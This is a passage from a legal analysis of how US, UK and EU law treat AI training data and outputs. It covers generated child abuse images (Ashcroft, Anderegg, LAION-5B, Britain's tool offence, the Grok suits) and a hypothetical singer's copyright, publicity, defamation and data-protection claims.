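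The exceptions leave some cases in doubt. In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued two podcasters over an hour-long special in a voice like his. Husch Blackwell notes that the podcasters had discussed on air how close the voice was, calling it "passable" and "exactly like" him. The special was introduced as an impersonation, but it told new jokes in Carlin's style and did not obviously make fun of him. The parties settled within months, so no judge decided whether it was closer to an impressionist's act or to Ford's commercial. Many such disputes might never reach a judge under NO FAKES, because the bill would have online platforms take down a replica after a complaint, and a platform that wants to avoid liability has little reason to first check whether the replica is a parody.

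## United States v. Anderegg and Britain's tool offence: generated images of child abuse

A publicity claim depends on whom people recognise in the output, but American law on sexual images of children started from how the pictures were made, because making one meant abusing a child. That reasoning is weaker for AI-generated pictures, which may show children who never existed. Two federal judges have suggested that it might still apply if the model was trained on pictures of real victims.

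### Why the Supreme Court allowed the ban

The First Amendment stops American governments from banning most speech, including pictures, but it does not protect obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a sexual work is obscene if, by community standards, it appeals to a "prurient" interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and, as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

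In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld New York's law against sexual performances by children, which applied even to material that was not obscene. Paul Ferber had sold two films to an undercover police officer, and the state's highest court had struck the law down, partly because it could also catch medical books. Most of the Supreme Court's reasons concern the child. Making the film involves abusing a child, the film remains as a permanent record whose circulation hurts the child again, and sales give producers a reason to abuse more children. A film with real artistic merit would do the same damage, so the Court did not require the material to meet the *Miller* test for obscenity.

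One customer's money hardly affects whether a producer of abuse images carries on, but all the customers' money together does. The Court did not require New York to show that Ferber's two sales had led to any particular act of abuse.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish someone for having obscene films in his own home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to abuse images of real children, reasoning that Ohio wanted to protect the victims by destroying the market, not to control what people thought.

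### Virtual images and the missing link

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any sexually explicit image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry sued, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law. The main reason for the ban upheld in *Ferber*, harm to the children used to make the images, did not apply to images made without any child.

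The government replied that virtual images could still lead to abuse. The Court called this causal link "contingent and indirect" because the harm depended on a later crime that might never happen. In tort terms, an image might be a but-for cause of a later crime but was too remote to be a legal cause.

The Court also rejected the government's more specific arguments. Offenders might use the images to groom children, but the state can't ban speech for adults just because a child might see it. The images might encourage offenders, but a tendency to encourage crime does not by itself justify a ban. The government said that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court thought this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if computer images sold just as well. Finally, police might struggle to tell real images from virtual ones, but the Court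 would not let the government suppress lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute.

The ruling did not protect obscene images. It also did not rule on altered photographs of real children, which the Court considered closer to the films in *Ferber*. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but warned that the government might have a stronger case once nobody could prove that a picture showed a real child. In 2002 virtual images came from computer graphics, so the justices had no reason to consider a program that had learned from photographs of victims.

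### Four federal definitions

Congress rewrote the law in the PROTECT Act of 2003. Federal law now covers four kinds of image. The first three fall under the statutory term "child pornography", and a separate obscenity statute covers the fourth.

| Kind of image | What the prosecutor has to show | Does a real child have to be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | Making the image involved a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct | Yes |
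| Indistinguishable image | An ordinary person would take the computer image for one of an actual minor | No, but the defendant can escape by proving that no actual minor was used |
| Identifiable child | Someone made or altered the image so that a recognisable real minor appears to take part | Yes, though nobody need have abused the child |
| Obscene depiction | The image, of any kind, depicts a minor in such conduct and is obscene | No |

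Congress added the defence because the definition of an indistinguishable image is close to the wording that the Court struck down. Under it, the defendant has to prove that the image was not produced "using any actual minor". This phrase is probably the strongest basis in the federal definitions for an argument about training data.

A prosecutor could argue that a generator "uses" every child whose photograph helped train it. On that reading no AI image could qualify for the defence, because any model that can draw a child learned to do so from photographs of real children, nearly all of them innocent. The protection in *Ashcroft* would then disappear for the whole technology. The phrase more naturally covers a child who took part in making the picture, which also fits the concern in *Ferber* with how producers treat children. A middle reading would count only abuse images in the training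 data, but the defendant would then have to prove that there were none among billions of pictures he had never seen.

A child is identifiable if they can be recognised by face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature, so a generated abuse image of a real child is illegal even if the model never trained on a photograph of abuse.

The obscenity statute expressly does not require that the child exist. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld Eddie Seaton's conviction for receiving obscene anime images. The court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional (Hall Approved, *United States v. Eddie Seaton*). In *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the case and described the image as a hand-drawn cartoon. A hand-drawn image involves no training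 data, so a conviction under the statute does not require a link to any.

### United States v. Anderegg

The case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, began in October 2023, when Meta reported images that an Instagram user had sent to a minor. The government says Anderegg generated them with Stable Diffusion. It charged him under the obscenity statute with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen.

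Anderegg argued that he had a right to produce and possess obscene material in his own home, according to The Independent. In 2025 Judge James Peterson accepted this argument only for possession, so he dismissed that charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Peterson.

Lee (2026), writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, first asked whether *Stanley* covered the case. The government said it did not, because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. But the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also wanted to limit *Stanley* to pictures of adults. Lee answered that the ruling had depended on the films being in a private home, not on what they showed.

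Lee then asked whether the government had a reason as strong as Ohio's in *Osborne*. The government conceded that the images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one. Its remaining arguments concerned grooming, encouragement, the market and the difficulty of telling real images from generated ones, and the Supreme Court had rejected them all in 2002.

The Supreme Court had left room for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but Lee found that the government had offered the same arguments as before. The court's own review of the research was inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people convicted of possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That doesn't show that the images caused the conduct, because the same people may be prone to both. In an earlier report,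 the Commission said that most research did not find that viewing such images, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sexual offences.

The ruling makes the statute unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's possession at home, and the other three charges survive. The distinction between possession and production is odd for generated images, because anyone who makes an image on his own laptop also possesses it there. If the production charge succeeds, the right to possess such images at home will do little to protect people who generate their own. The appeals court did not decide whether private production has any protection.

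The government did not argue that Stable Diffusion had learned from images of real victims. Judge Lee raised the point in a concurrence, which a second member of the three-judge panel joined. In the text reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), he noted that a major training dataset contained hundreds of abuse images, so demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. Lee thought this could revive the concerns in *Osborne*, but he said the record was too thin to decide the question and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

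### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The dataset was LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, which the German non-profit LAION had gathered automatically. It did not include the pictures, so developers had to download them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the dataset.

Thiel (2023) searched the index for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published by the Stanford Internet Observatory. Most American institutions may not lawfully view such images, so researchers compare the files' digital fingerprints with those of images that child-protection bodies have already identified, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations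 confirmed 1,008 of them. This is probably an undercount, because fingerprint matching mainly finds images that somebody has already reported.

LAION took its datasets down in December 2023 and told Fortune (2023) that it had a zero-tolerance policy for illegal content. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford team.

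It is less clear whether the models had learned from these pictures. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that they had trained directly on such material. Stability AI replied that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Both could be true if the filter missed some pictures. LAION had also filtered the data and admitted that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

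### Does training on real victims restore the link?

*Ashcroft* protected virtual images because nobody had abused a child to make them. The argument for restoring the link is that if a model learned from photographs of abuse, its output depends partly on the abuse of a real child.

How much abuse photographs in the training data contributed to a generated image depends on what the model would have produced without them. The usual argument is that a model can combine things it learned separately from lawful pictures, and Thiel writes that the Observatory's earlier work had assumed this. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* adds that public models trained on both a lot of explicit material and pictures of children, and that the two overlap in some of the data. If the lawful pictures are enough, removing the unlawful ones would change little, so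 the unlawful ones would not be a but-for cause of the output.

Thiel concludes that so few images did not necessarily change the outputs much beyond what the model could do by combining concepts, but that they probably had some influence, especially where pictures of the same victim appeared repeatedly. Retraining the model without these images would test this, but a researcher who generated abuse images to measure the difference could be committing a crime.

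The causal claim, then, is weak for a general-purpose model but much stronger for a model that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says that offenders fine-tune models in this way, sometimes to reproduce the likeness of a particular child. Its factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

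Lee's argument is that demand for generated images may give people a reason to abuse more children, much as the market for films did in *Ferber*. It does not require proof that a particular output depended on a particular photograph. Such an incentive seems unlikely for LAION-5B, because an automated program collected links to pictures that were already online and paid nobody for them. But according to the Home Office, offenders sell fine-tuned models for significant profits. These sellers may want new pictures to train on, which is a good reason to ban the trade in such models but a poor reason to treat every generated image as if it recorded a crime.

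A victim might also object that a company used the picture of her abuse at all, whatever its model produces. *Ferber* gives her some support, because it treats each further circulation as a new harm. Existing law already covers much of this objection, since knowingly possessing the photograph is a crime whatever the outputs look like. If an output shows her recognisably, the identifiable-child definition covers it. The training argument would add much to existing law only where a generated picture looks nothing like her, and such a picture records nothing about her.

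Making the legality of private possession depend on a model's training data would have awkward results. Suppose two men privately generate very similar obscene images of a child who doesn't exist, one with a model trained on LAION-5B and the other with a model trained on a clean dataset. The first man could go to prison for keeping the image at home and the second could not, although neither knew what was in the data. The two images would be equally dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to groom a child. Taken literally, the argument would also taint a landscape generated by the first model, because the same training produced the model's weights.

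The government's better argument is probably Thomas's. If real and generated pictures look the same, a jury can't tell from the picture alone whether it shows a real child, so prosecutors have to identify the victim. Lee cites testimony that generated images already take up investigators' time and hinder the search for real victims. These problems would be a reason to restrict the images whatever the model was trained on. The Seventh Circuit could not accept Thomas's argument because the Supreme Court rejected it in 2002, but the Court is free to reconsider.

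### Britain's offence for tools

British law already prohibited indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, which look like photographs however they were made, and certain drawn or computer-generated images of children. It did not cover models adapted to produce such images.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images or making their creation easier. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a file of model weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Home Office says that equivalent rules will apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

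Britain's tool offence is the clearest example of the purpose link. The prosecutor has to prove what somebody made or adapted the tool for, but not what it was trained on. A model fine-tuned entirely on lawful pictures would count if its maker had adapted it to create abuse images, but a general image generator would not count merely because its training data accidentally included a few. As with a cloned voice, the training data could still be evidence of the purpose.

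The Home Office says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for these images. The Act contains neither the word "optimise" nor an exemption for developers. The words "made or adapted for use" protect them, and a court would probably hold that a company which foresees misuse of a general model has not made it for that use. The phrase about making creation easier leaves some doubt. A clause requiring this to be the tool's main purpose, like the one in Tennessee's voice-cloning law, would have clarified the government's intention.

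The Act gives defendants a defence if they prove that they received a generator unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. Internet companies that only transmit or temporarily store a file are exempt, and hosts are exempt if they did not know what they were storing and remove it promptly once they do. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

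An offence this broad could also catch people who test models for safety. The Act has defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and work on preventing or investigating crime. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) set out a further "technology testing defence", which the government proposed in November 2025. It lets a minister authorise organisations to hold such generators for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. Developers who can't lawfully test a safeguard can't be sure that it works. But the Act only gives the minister a power to permit testing, so the defence protects nobody until the minister uses it.

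Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but it takes effect only on a day that the government sets by regulations. A first group of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but in late August the Act's official text still marked section 72 as prospective. Parliament also created similar offences for tools that make fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences in October.

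### Grok and general-purpose tools

A purpose test works well for a model that somebody has adapted to make abuse images, but it is harder to apply to general-purpose tools. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions and writes code as well as making pictures. In 2026 several groups of claimants sued over sexual images it allegedly produced.

A class action that began with three women gained new plaintiffs in July, including a minor who says a relative used Grok to make abuse images from a photograph of her (SC Media, *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs*, 2026). In August another woman made a claim based on her childhood photos (Chen, *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*, 2026). In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes of women or move it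 to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

If the claims are true, the victim's likeness came from a photograph that a user gave to Grok. The output drew on that photograph as directly as a chatbot's summary draws on a news article it has fetched. The children are real and recognisable, so *Ashcroft* doesn't protect the images. Removing every abuse image from Grok's training data might not have prevented any of this, but blocking requests to sexualise photographs of children would have.

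The July complaint also accuses Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material, and of releasing the model without adequate safeguards and later weakening stronger ones after users complained. The second accusation is more useful to the claimants. Suppose one company trains on data with abuse images hidden in it but reliably blocks abusive outputs, while another trains on clean data and blocks nothing. A girl whose classmate turns her photograph into an abuse image has a complaint against the second company, but she was not harmed by the first company's data. Training data would help her case mainly as evidence that a company knew what its model might produce and had reason to block it.

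A separate proposed class action, filed in August, does depend on training data. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, it alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and then trains Grok on them. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) also reports an allegation that xAI designed the chatbot to produce explicit material to keep users engaged. If xAI knowingly copied illegal images for training, it could be liable for that copying even if Grok never produced another one. The survivor's claim would be easier to prove if it rested on the copying because, like a novelist suing for copyright infringement, she would have difficulty showing that pictures of her had influenced a particular output.

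xAI has tried to place the blame on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate abuse images, while other claimants were arguing that the company itself was responsible, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. The two positions are compatible. A user who asks for an illegal image can be guilty of a crime, and the company can still owe the victim compensation if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Unlike a copyright judge applying the volitional conduct rule, a court that is judging a company's safeguards need not choose between them.

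In November two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) states a central allegation in its title. That allegation applies the purpose test to one feature of Grok, which is better than applying it to the whole chatbot. But a feature designed for adult nudity is not designed for images of children, and adults may lawfully consent to nude pictures. The attorneys general would still need to show that the company did too little to keep children and non-consenting adults out of the images. No court has decided any of these claims on the merits.

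Legislators have to decide how broadly to regulate general-purpose tools. Minnesota passed a law against "nudify" apps, which generate nude pictures of real people, and xAI sued to block it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge questioned why the company had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Techdirt dislikes both Musk and the apps but thinks the law is not tailored narrowly enough to the apps. A law that covers any tool capable of making such pictures would include ordinary photo-editing software, while one limited to tools made for the purpose would miss most of what the claimants say Grok did. A duty to take reasonable precautions would avoid both problems, though developers would need lawful ways to test whether their precautions work.

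## The same model under each body of law: what changes if the data is removed

One model can break copyright, privacy, publicity and defamation law in a single afternoon, so it is easiest to compare these laws on one set of facts. Suppose a Californian company trains a general-purpose model in the United States, partly on material by and about Ines Calder, an invented singer who writes her own songs and owns all the rights in them. The training data include her lyrics, her recordings and several hundred web pages about her. The company runs the model on servers in Virginia, London and Frankfurt, with web search switched off. Three users get three outputs:

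- a word-for-word verse of her song "Low Tide Road", in which she names her brother and the clinic that treated him for addiction
- a new song, with new words and a new tune, in a voice that her fans take for hers
- a statement that she went to prison for stealing from a children's charity, which is false

### With her material in the training data

Calder's strongest claim is over the verse. In Germany the company would probably lose on two counts, because the Munich court held in the Suno case that storing songs in a model and giving them to users infringe separate rights, as the law firm CMS explains. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the ruling covers models that reproduce works on relatively simple prompts, and a request for the second verse of a named song is a very simple prompt.

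An American judge would easily find access to the verse and similarity in the output, but the company could argue that the user made the copy by asking for it. Lemley and Cooper would expect the judge to find that the model contains a copy, since it produces the verse on request. English courts have less precedent to follow because Getty dropped its claim over outputs, but copying a whole verse would normally infringe.

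The new song does not infringe the copyright in her recordings in any of the three places, because that right covers the recorded sounds and the model generated new ones. Calder might argue that everything the model generates derives from the songs it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper note that a federal court in California dismissed a similar claim in 2024, in which authors argued that every output of a model trained on their books was an infringing derivative work.

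Her claim over the voice is stronger, but it varies by country. In the United States she would have a good publicity claim if the company had set out to imitate her, and a much weaker one if a user had happened to get the voice by describing it. Britain has no general right of publicity, so Calder would have to sue for passing off, which means misleading the public about whose goods or endorsement they are getting. A clear "AI-generated" label might defeat that claim. EU law mostly leaves this to national courts. German courts protect the voice as part of a general right of personality, so she would probably succeed there, at least against whoever released the song.

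The prison story falls under defamation law, which protects reputation against false statements. As a public figure in the United States, Calder would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, which is hard when nobody at the company had read the answer. In England she would not have to prove fault, but she would have to show serious harm to her reputation, and a single reader who didn't believe the story may not be enough.

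In the EU she could also rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, and Britain has kept a similar rule. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, argues that the principle should not cover every error. A wrong date of birth in a casual answer is trivial, but the same mistake matters if an AI agent puts it in an application for an identity card. Some falsehoods are grave enough to breach the principle in any context, presumably including a false claim that someone was sent to prison for robbing a charity.

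German law adds a duty to respond to complaints. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for an autocomplete suggestion if it knew that the suggestion violated somebody's rights and did not act. Hacker thinks this applies even more strongly to generative models because they are far more powerful than autocomplete. Under German personality law, the seriousness of the falsehood also matters. GEMA lost its claim over garbled lyrics because the changes did not seriously infringe the songwriters' rights, according to MME (2026). Falsely claiming that someone committed a crime is much more serious.

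### Without her material

Suppose none of this material had been in the training data. That means leaving out more than Cohen's clean room does, which excludes only a work and everything derived from it. A magazine profile that quotes none of Calder's lyrics does not derive from her songs, so it would stay in the clean room. To test all three outputs, the company also has to leave out every page that mentions her.

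Without Calder's songs in its training data, the model would almost never write the whole verse by chance. If the verse still appeared, by far the most likely explanation would be that the company had missed a copy. If the match were luck, she would have no copyright claim in any of the three places, because independent creation is not copying.

The service could still reproduce her songs after they are removed from the training data. If the company switched web search on, the model could fetch the verse from a lyrics site. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that the index behind such a search, unlike the model, does store copies. A user could also paste the verse into the prompt and ask the model to sing it. Conventus Law reports that GEMA's exhibits against Suno used prompts made up of the lyrics, a style tag and the title. When the prompt supplies the words, only the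 tune can show that the model learned the song.

The model could also still imitate Calder's voice after the data was removed, if a user uploaded a clip of her or the company had trained the model on a paid soundalike. Her claims would be much the same, because they depend on whom listeners recognise, what the company intended or whether buyers were misled. Intent would be harder to prove, since the company's training records would no longer contain her name. If the likeness were pure chance, she would probably lose in the United States. In Britain she could still win if buyers were misled, because passing off does not require intent.

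The effect of removing data on the prison story depends on where the story came from. If it came from a gossip site in the training data, removing the site might stop the model from repeating it. If the model invented the story, removal could make matters worse, because a model trained on nothing about Calder has fewer true facts to draw on. The legal result would be the same in all three places, since a false statement harms her reputation whether the model learned it or made it up. In the United States, the training data could still be evidence about fault, because a company whose model had repeated a reputable newspaper would look less reckless.

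The table gives the likely results, using Germany as the example of national law in the EU. The last column covers the case where the same output appears even though her material was never in the training data.

| Output and claim | United States | United Kingdom | EU | Does liability survive removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse: copyright | Probably infringes, but the user may be the copier | Probably infringes | Infringes, on the Munich rulings | No |
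| New song: copyright | No claim | No claim | No claim | There was none |
| New song: voice | Good claim if the imitation was deliberate | Claim only if the public is misled | Probable claim under national law | Yes, though intent is harder to prove |
| Prison story: defamation | Claim only if the company knew or was reckless | Claim if the harm is serious | Probable claim, at least after a complaint | Yes |
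| Prison story: data protection | No general federal law | Probable breach | Probable breach | Yes |
| No output, but the weights hold the verse: copyright | Untested, but probably a copy if extraction is easy | Unsettled | A copy, on the Munich rulings | No |

Removing the data changes little under child-protection law, because a generated abuse image of a recognisable child, or a model adapted to make one, is illegal even if the training data contained no abuse images.

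### What removal does not fix

Removing the data can end a claim without helping the claimant much. Like the romance writer, Calder would lose almost as many listeners if the model were trained only on other people's work, but she could no longer argue market dilution, because the company would not have copied anything of hers.

The company could also be liable for how it got her material, even if it never trained on it. If it downloaded her albums from a pirate site and then decided not to use them, it would satisfy the removal test, but Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic's pirated library suggests that the downloads could still infringe copyright.

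Data protection law works similarly for the web pages, and the pages about her brother's addiction are the hardest to justify. The GDPR treats health information as a special category, and legitimate interest alone doesn't justify using it. Hacker considers this the main legal dispute over AI training, because developers need a specific exception and often have none. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne nevertheless let Meta go ahead, reasoning that the AI Act implicitly limits the rule. Hacker calls that judgment "spectacularly misguided", though he also thinks most commercial AI training in the EU is close to impossible without a new exemption. If Hacker is right, using the pages about her brother breaks the law even if the model never mentions him.

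Some European rules about training data can still apply to the company if it trains in California. The AI Act requires providers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. According to Hacker, a company that ignored Calder's opt-out while training abroad could therefore breach the AI Act without infringing her copyright. He thinks this rule is a mistake, because if other countries copied it, every developer would have to follow many conflicting copyright laws.

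Removing the data matters least where the law regulates the design of a tool, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act could still apply if the company sold a "Calder voice pack".

### Inconsistency or different purposes

These results could mean that the law contradicts itself about what a model contains. Calder's verse is a good test because it is both a copyrighted lyric and health information about her brother. On the Munich court's reasoning, the weights contain the verse, but on the Hamburg data protection commissioner's reasoning, a language model contains no personal data. These two German authorities would be describing the same few dozen words in the same model.

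On the other reading, each law protects a different interest and so rightly applies its own test. Copyright gives Calder control over copies of her song, while data protection limits what strangers can find out about her brother. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) similarly wrote in the Gemini case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

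Laws with different purposes can justifiably use different thresholds. Hacker would treat the weights as a copy if a typical user could extract the work with reasonable effort, whereas data protection law also considers more determined people. If the verse came out only once in 50,000 attempts, the weights could fail to count as a copy of the song but still hold personal data, because a blackmailer might try that many times.

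The burden of proof also differs. Calder has to prove that the company copied her verse, while under the EU regulators' approach the company has to prove that its model is anonymous. If nobody can show whether the verse is in the weights, the company could win the copyright case and lose the privacy case on the same evidence.

But a difference of purpose cannot explain a disagreement about whether the model can reproduce the verse. In Calder's case, a user got the verse by typing the song's title. If a privacy regulator then said that the weights hold only fragments from which nobody could recover it, the regulator would be wrong. Lemley and Cooper compare memorisation to a weighted die that rolls a three 95% of the time, so weights can be the product of learned patterns and also contain a verse. A developer that tells one court that its weights hold only patterns, and another that it cannot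 remove Calder's lyrics, should have to explain how both can be true.

Some findings of fact that seem to conflict are compatible, as those in *GEMA* and *Getty* largely were. In the Suno case, according to Conventus Law, the company's processing rounded the audio so coarsely that the finished model does not contain the recordings, yet the court found that it had memorised the songs. Both findings can be true because a tune can survive the loss of detail that makes a particular recording recognisable. A company could therefore owe Calder something as a songwriter and nothing as the owner of the recordings.

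Disagreements about responsibility are different, because two countries can give different answers without either being wrong. A German judge who holds the company responsible for the verse and an American judge who holds the user responsible may agree entirely about what the model contains. Cohen proposes another way to divide the cost, under which the provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Calder's compensation would then depend on how carefully the company had removed duplicates, which experts for both sides could assess by examining the data. But no experiment could prove the rule itself right or wrong, because it is about who should pay.

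Most of the differences in the table can therefore be explained by the laws' different purposes. The authorities are inconsistent only where they disagree about what someone can recover from the weights. A practical remedy would be to run one extraction test with proper controls and let each court or regulator apply its own threshold to the result. If the model produced the verse in nine attempts out of ten, that finding would be as useful to a privacy regulator as to a copyright judge.

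Agreement on the facts would not settle the remedies. Hacker compares the weights to encrypted information, with prompts as the keys. He sees the same difficulty in copyright and data protection, because protected material is mixed into the weights and engineers can hardly remove it without damaging the rest. Yet he recommends different solutions. For copyright, he would let companies train models on works, and even let the models memorise them, in return for payments to authors through collecting societies when outputs draw on their works. For personal data, he would have the legislature decide what companies may do, because people have no working market in which to sell their data to developers.

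These solutions conflict when both laws protect the same passage. Under the copyright scheme, the company could keep "Low Tide Road" in its weights and pay Calder whenever the model output the verse. That would not help her brother, who wants nobody to read it. Hacker proposes an exemption that would let companies keep models containing sensitive personal data, but only with safeguards and in listed high-impact sectors such as medicine. A chatbot that recites song lyrics would probably not qualify, so the company could pay for the verse and still have no right to keep it in the model.

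## Does economic interest explain the differences?

The purpose of each law explained most of the differences in Ines Calder's case. Her lawyer might suspect a more cynical explanation, that courts and governments are most lenient where strict rules would cost AI developers most. To test this, call a rule strict if it makes a developer liable even when the link between training data and output is thin or absent. Call it lenient if the claimant has to prove a close link, or if an exception excuses the developer.

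The measure of cost must not depend on who won, and licence fees are the obvious choice. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came to roughly $3,000 a book, and at that price licences for the seven million books it had downloaded would cost $21 billion. A publisher would surely charge far less for a licence than it would accept to settle a piracy claim, but even a tenth of that total is $2.1 billion. By contrast, LAION removed only 2,236 links to clear known abuse images from its dataset, and a company that wants a synthetic voice can hire an actor. If economic interest explains the differences, the rules should therefore be lenient on training with copyrighted or personal material and strict on cloned voices and abuse images.

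That is roughly what the law looks like, but three other explanations predict much of the same pattern.

| Explanation | What makes a rule strict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic interest | Developers can comply cheaply | A strict rule that costs large developers a lot |
| Different protected interests | The harm is grave, or the claimant controls the thing taken | Different results for the same harm, depending on the defendant |
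| Ease of proof | Claimants can show the link | A claimant with excellent evidence who still loses |
| Constitutional limits on speech law | The constitution does not protect the output | The same leniency in a country without those limits |

The law on child sexual abuse images cannot show whether economic interest or severity of harm explains the differences. The harm is gravest there and compliance costs developers little, so both explanations predict strict rules. Cases where the two explanations predict different rules are more useful.

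### What Google asks for

Google, a large AI developer, recommends regulating "outputs, not inputs" in its policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It wants training on public web data to remain fair use, and compares such training to an art student walking through a gallery. Copyright would then apply only when a particular text or image copies an existing work. Google now opposes filters meant to detect outputs that are "too similar" to an earlier work, and prefers that owners report copies and ask for their removal. Its earlier post, *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, had described filters as a way to restrict substantially similar outputs.

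Reporting works fairly well for YouTube videos, which anyone can see. It would do little to help Calder, because the chatbot gave her verse to one stranger in a private conversation and she would probably never find out.

Google accepts stricter rules elsewhere. It supports laws requiring chatbots to filter sexual content for child users and respond safely to users who mention self-harm. It also supports mandatory watermarks on generated media and a national standard against unauthorised digital replicas of people. On privacy, it recommends technical standards and user controls but does not propose new limits on training with personal information from the web.

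These preferences match the economic-interest claim almost perfectly, but they are evidence only about Google, and a rule that suits Google may still be a good rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has long defended fair use, also rejects market dilution. According to Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs*, the group fears that the theory could let publishers veto any work that might compete with theirs. The link to Google's money is clearer for *AI, Copyright and the Public Good* (Williamson, 2025), which was written for the company and reaches the outputs-only conclusion.

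### Growth aims and the threat to train abroad

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the *New York Times* and other copyright owners. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the brief appears to be the government's first intervention in these cases and has only advisory weight. The brief, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), opens with the president's policy of "global AI dominance". The department argues that licence fees would leave training to the few companies rich enough to pay, act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", and help competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright.

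Yet the department took no position on whether paid licensing would be feasible, so it warned the judge about cost without giving an estimate. It also made ordinary legal arguments, the best of which is that nobody can own a genre. It called Judge Chhabria's reasoning about market dilution "deeply flawed", although the Copyright Office, part of the same government, had seen a serious risk of dilution a year earlier. In its brief, the department also mentioned the president's support for a federal law on digital replicas, so the government, like Google, is lenient on training but strict on replicas of voices and faces.

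In Britain, Google argues that AI training will move to other countries. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) quotes its UK head of public policy, Katie O'Donovan, saying that companies that want to train a model "have to go to a different jurisdiction". The Justice Department made a similar argument in New York, warning about rivals in countries with even weaker rules. If every government accepted this argument, copyright owners everywhere would get only as much protection as the most lenient country gives.

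O'Donovan is probably right about where companies build their data centres. But training abroad avoids a copyright claim only if the strict country also lets the finished model in, and each country can decide that for itself. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes Getty's claim about imported models as a novel attempt to block that route. Because the High Court rejected the claim, companies that train elsewhere "face little legal threat" in the UK, according to Gringras and Righini (2025) in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. When the judge gave permission to appeal, she mentioned "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*. The Munich court has already shown, in the Suno case, that a European court can rule on training done in the US.

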